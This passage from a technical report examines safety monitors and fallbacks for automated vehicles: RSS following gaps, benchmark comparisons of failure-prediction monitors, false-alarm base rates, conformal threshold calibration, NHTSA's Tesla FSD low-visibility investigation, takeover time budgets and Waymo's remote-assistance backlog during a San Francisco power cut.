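Path checks need no examples of failure. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) mentions Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe motion. Its rule for following another car requires a gap of at least

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the rear car's speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time and b its braking afterwards. The front car travels at u and might brake as hard as B. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap has to be 55 m. The rule works only for vehicles the system has detected. TransFuser++ predicted no bounding box for some large obstacles in its lane, so a check that used its detections would have accepted the path.

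For vision-language-action models, *Drive the Thoughts* adds another signal by checking whether the planned path matches the manoeuvre described in the model's written reasoning. The check misses errors that the plan and the explanation share. Monitoring the explanation for changes isn't sufficient either, since Alpamayo R1 often gave the same explanation when its plan changed.

### How early monitors detect failures

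In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared four monitors on three end-to-end models in Bench2Drive. They counted collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route as failures. Their own monitor, SRP, applies learned weights to the policy's internal signals about other road users, the car and the map, and combines them into one risk score. Temporal consistency measures how much the policy's recent plans and controls have changed. Task-Aware Risk and TRFD generate alternative traffic around the car and estimate how well the current plan would work in it.

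The table uses thresholds that allowed alarms in up to 5% of safe frames. AUC is the chance that a random frame from the two seconds before a failure scores higher than a random safe frame, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The mean warning time counts missed failures as zero.

| Policy | Monitor | AUC | Failures detected (%) | Mean warning (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 50.5 | 0.63 |
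| DriveTransformer | Task-Aware Risk | 0.570 | 43.1 | 0.53 |
| DriveTransformer | TRFD | 0.496 | 32.0 | 0.34 |
| DriveTransformer | SRP | 0.833 | 49.7 | 0.70 |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 57.3 | 0.77 |
| UniAD | Task-Aware Risk | 0.506 | 33.9 | 0.46 |
| UniAD | TRFD | 0.520 | 48.9 | 0.65 |
| UniAD | SRP | 0.868 | 72.5 | 1.12 |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 72.3 | 1.16 |
| VAD | Task-Aware Risk | 0.677 | 73.9 | 0.87 |
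| VAD | TRFD | 0.639 | 66.7 | 0.85 |
| VAD | SRP | 0.853 | 71.3 | 1.23 |

Even the better monitors missed more than a quarter of the failures. When SRP detected one, the warning came 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead on average. The test counted only alarms in the last two seconds, so it can't show whether any monitor would have given a useful warning earlier.

The detection rates make the monitors look better than they are, because some detections happen by chance. TRFD was no better than guessing on DriveTransformer but still "detected" 32% of the failures. Each two-second window has 40 simulator steps, so a monitor that raised alarms at random in 5% of steps would raise at least one in 87% of windows. Real alarms come in clusters, which makes chance detections less common but doesn't eliminate them. A 5% false alarm rate also means about three minutes of false alarms in every hour of safe driving.

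Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds in the table on the test routes, which would not be possible in deployment. With thresholds fixed beforehand on other routes, SRP detected the most failures on UniAD and VAD. On DriveTransformer, temporal consistency detected 60.1% of failures and SRP 43.7%. The test has only 44 routes and counts at most one failure per route, so small differences between monitors are weak evidence that one is better.

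Researchers disagree about whether a monitor needs the policy's internal signals. Advani and colleagues tested VAD on nuScenes and defined failure as an average path error above 2 m. A predictor trained on the internal planning signals had an AUC of 0.868. Another predictor, which used only 24 numbers describing the car's state, the route command and the planned path, reached 0.924. Adding the internal signals did not clearly improve it. The car's speed may explain part of this result, because errors in metres tend to grow with speed. But they found the same pattern for other failures, including plans that came close to other road users or touched the road boundary.

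The two studies' results may differ because of training. Advani and colleagues trained both predictors on failures, whereas the rival monitors in Liang and colleagues' main comparison had mostly not been trained on them. SRP's advantage may therefore come more from training on failures than from access to the network. If so, a supplier or outside tester who can't inspect a policy's internals can still build a competitive monitor from the policy's plans.

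Novelty was a weaker signal in Advani and colleagues' other test, which used a model that draws lane maps from camera images. The best novelty detector scored 0.729, compared with 0.780 for a predictor trained on internal signals and 0.825 for one trained on the model's outputs. Even after rejecting the 40% of frames that the output-based predictor rated riskiest, 23% of the remaining frames had errors above the limit.

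Engineers often require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. This removes brief false alarms but also lowers the detection rate. In *EvoEye* (2026), the detection rate of the paper's own monitor fell to 34.7% when ten consecutive warnings were required. *AutoAgent0* describes an uncertainty monitor that needed three consecutive warnings to intervene. The warning did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian. With RSS and two other checks, the car avoided the collision.

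A correct warning can also have no effect. In another encounter in *AutoAgent0*, RSS requested braking for crossing animals, but the software that chose between plans kept the original one because it scored higher. The car braked later and still hit the animals. Waymo's car in San Antonio likewise detected the floodwater before driving into it. The monitor and the response therefore have to be tested together.

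### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of dangerous minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. If one minute in 10,000 is dangerous, a million minutes of driving divide as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous minutes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe minutes | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All minutes | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. A driver would get a false alarm every 100 minutes and a real one about every 175 hours, so most people would soon stop reacting to them. In a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars, the monitor would produce ten false alarms a minute.

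The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% for half of the alarms to be real. Engineers could instead require two such monitors to agree before raising an alarm. If their errors were independent, 47% of the alarms would be real and the pair would detect 90% of the dangerous minutes. But two monitors that use the same cameras or the same object detections would probably make correlated errors.

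The same monitor is much more useful where danger is more common, because a larger share of its alarms are real. If one minute in 100 is dangerous on rainy nights, 49% of the alarms on those nights are real. Engineers can therefore use a stricter threshold in ordinary conditions and a more sensitive one near the edge of the ODD.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the vehicle does in response. Slowing by 10 km/h for a minute has little downside, so a weak signal can justify it. An emergency stop on a motorway is itself dangerous, so it needs much stronger evidence.

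### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the threshold that guarantees a limit on the share of missed dangers, under one condition. Engineers collect n dangerous episodes that they did not use to train the monitor. For each one, they note the highest score that the monitor reached while there was still time to respond. To miss at most a fraction α of future episodes, they then take three steps:

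1. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate k = α(n + 1) and round down.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, and raise an alarm whenever the score reaches it.

With 199 episodes and α = 5%, k is 10. If a new episode comes from the same source as the 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the scores are ranked together. The monitor misses the episode only if its score is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. Limiting the chance of a miss to 5% requires at least 19 episodes, and limiting it to 1% requires at least 99.

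The guarantee holds for any monitor, however poor, because it doesn't limit false alarms. A poor monitor's threshold ends up so low that alarms are almost constant. Engineers can instead apply the same procedure to safe minutes to limit false alarms, but then misses have no guaranteed limit.

The 5% limit also applies to the average over all episodes. If a tenth of the episodes happen on rainy nights, the monitor could miss half of those and none of the others and still meet the limit.

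The guarantee no longer applies when the distribution of episodes shifts after calibration. Suppose the robotaxi moves to a new city where 10% of dangerous episodes are of a kind missing from the calibration set. If the monitor misses all of these and still misses 5% of the rest, its miss rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. In general, if the distribution of episodes shifts by at most δ (the largest change in the probability of any event), the miss rate can be as high as α + δ.

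If engineers can bound δ, they can calibrate more strictly. To stay at 5% despite a shift of up to 4%, they would use α = 1%, which puts the threshold at the second-lowest of the 199 scores and increases false alarms. If they know how much more common each kind of episode is in the new city, they can reweight the old episodes, as in importance sampling. Neither remedy works well for a danger that nobody has recorded, because engineers have no basis for estimating its share.

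The shift can exist from the first day, because real dangerous episodes are rare and most calibration sets would have to come from simulation or from a search for failures. The guarantee then applies to other episodes produced the same way, and only indirectly to real driving.

### Tesla's low-visibility warnings

The most detailed public case of a disputed monitor concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when the cameras record too little and warn the driver.

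On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes with FSD engaged, one of which killed a pedestrian.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the case had grown to cover 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) finds that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, where the system gave a late alert or did not detect the problem. In each of these additional crashes,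 FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that, if installed, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also believed that crashes might be missing from the count, because limits in Tesla's data and labels prevented a uniform search.

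On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For each condition in which FSD hands control to the driver, it asked for the time

- from when the obscured area first comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
- from first detection until the alert;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

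NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requested counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the system, and details of any changes meant to reduce false braking. Those counts are needed to judge whether Tesla accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms. NHTSA also requested the sizes of the training, validation and test datasets for both versions and a sample of the training data, so at least part of this monitor appears to be a learned classifier. That doesn't mean the driving policy caused the crashes.

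Tesla generally holds that the driver is responsible. Its manuals require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive, as Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, noted in a 2025 message to the company. An article about a separate FSD investigation, published by the Canadian freedom-of-information group FIPA, says Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation from glare. Transport Topics reports that the company did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions about the March upgrade.

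A Level 2 system relies on the driver to supervise it, and a driver can usually see fog or feel dazzled without an alert. But the driver can't see how much of the scene the cameras are capturing. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to intervene. Its letter quotes Tesla's public statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims has less reason to take over when visibility falls.

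The nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails, because NHTSA selected only drives that ended in a crash and so left out any on which an early alert led the driver to take over. The counts and mileage that NHTSA requested would help to estimate that rate.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, but not for those about timing and the softened alert (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall. By early December, the public record showed neither outcome.

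### The time budget at 30 m/s

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 30 metres for every second of delay. Suppose it comes round a bend into thick fog or low sun. The table gives assumed times for each stage of the response, for a supervised car and for one that brakes by itself. Both cars brake at 6 m/s².

| Stage | Supervised (s) | Supervised (m) | Driverless (s) | Driverless (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
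| From onset to detection | 1.0 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |
| From detection to alert or braking decision | 0.5 | 15 | 0.5 | 15 |
| From alert to the driver's braking | 2.5 | 75 | – | – |
| Braking to a standstill | 5.0 | 75 | 5.0 | 75 |
| Total | 9.0 | 195 | 6.5 | 120 |

At 108 km/h, an alert one second before impact gives the driver 30 m, which the car covers before most people could begin to brake. SRP's mean warnings of 0.7 to 1.2 seconds would correspond to 21 to 37 m. They are too short for a driver to take over, but automatic braking for 1.2 seconds would cut the speed to about 82 km/h.

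The takeover time is the least certain entry. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average time ranged from about 0.7 to 20 seconds across studies. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had no other task, and when the request included a sound or vibration. Drivers will therefore probably respond more slowly to a yellow visual alert without a chime, although an attentive driver may already have reacted to the fog.

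A Level 3 user needs more time because they may have stopped watching the road. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the user at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. At 30 m/s, the car travels 300 m in that time, so the system has to predict the limit from a map, a forecast or the conditions ahead.

The car can also slow down before any obstacle appears. Suppose visibility is 100 m and a stationary car is just beyond that distance. With the delays in the table, a driverless car can stop in time from 96 km/h, but a supervised car only from 65 km/h. If visibility falls to 50 m, these speeds drop to 62 and 37 km/h. A monitor that slows the car as visibility falls therefore prevents crashes that an alarm about the obstacle would come too late to prevent.

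### Where to stop

When a driverless car reaches its limit, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list almost 30 reasons for such a manoeuvre in privately owned cars, including a faulty sensor, a lost radio connection, flash ice, unclear signs and a passenger grabbing the controls. They stress that the lowest risk available at that moment may still be unacceptable.

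The hard shoulder is usually the safest place to stop on a motorway, but stopping there takes time. Braking gently at 2.5 m/s² from 30 m/s takes 12 seconds and 180 m. The car also needs working sensors to change lanes, so one that has lost its cameras may have to stop in its current lane.

Stopping in a live lane shifts the danger to the traffic behind. A driver who approaches at 30 m/s (108 km/h), takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 109 m to stop. If it is dark and the driver realises only at 60 m that the car ahead is stationary, the driver hits it at about 95 km/h.

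*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, in which a Tesla stopped in a live motorway lane at night. Other vehicles hit the stopped cars, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports to NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was engaged and that each car was at 0 mph. It redacted the accounts of the crashes and the software versions, so it isn't public why the cars stopped or whether the system stopped them. The crashes show how dangerous it is to stop in a live lane, but they aren't evidence of a faulty fallback.

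Moving a car after it has stopped is also risky. If a faulty car moves from the lane towards the shoulder, it may swerve because of the fault, lose its connection halfway or surprise drivers who expect it to stay still. According to Kröger and Brettin, existing rules barely cover this stage. EU rules let the car leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. Under German rules, a remote supervisor reviews manoeuvres that the car proposes, while in Switzerland only a driver on site may move a car that can't move itself. The rules don't cover situations where both staying and moving are unacceptable.

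Kröger and Brettin suggest limiting the ODD to places where the car can make an acceptable stop, even if it can drive well elsewhere. The robotaxi's boundary entry similarly requires exits no more than 3 km apart. This requirement is not enough for a sudden failure, and a stricter entry would also require a continuous hard shoulder. Kröger and Brettin's analysis rests on workshops with at most eight people and on illustrative risk levels, so it identifies the decisions but not how often each one arises.

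### When many cars need help at once

Companies that run driverless cars use remote staff to resolve situations that a car can't interpret with confidence. Kröger and Brettin point out that a remote operator may have to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly after a long quiet period, with incomplete data and perhaps several vehicles to oversee, and they consider errors likely. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was one such error, made in response to a single request on a clear morning.

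A single cause can also produce hundreds of requests at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars. It announced an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

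An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each of which normally makes one request every four hours, for a total of 3.3 requests a minute. Ten assistants who need a minute for each request can handle ten a minute. During a power cut, each car meets a dark signal every five minutes and asks for help at one in ten of them, which adds 16 requests a minute. The backlog then grows by about nine requests a minute. After 20 minutes, about 190 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 19 minutes to reach an assistant. A real queue would grow somewhat more slowly, because a waiting car makes no new requests.

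Hiring enough assistants for the worst day would leave most of them idle on every other day. It is cheaper to reduce the number of requests, for instance by confirming a power cut once for every car in the area. Each car also needs a safe default for when nobody answers, such as pulling over beyond the junction. This default must work without the mobile network, which a power cut can also disable.

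A blocked junction matters most when it delays an emergency vehicle. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that in July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to stop driverless cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. A test of the fallback should therefore involve many cars at once, with the traffic signals out, too few assistants and an ambulance trying to get through.
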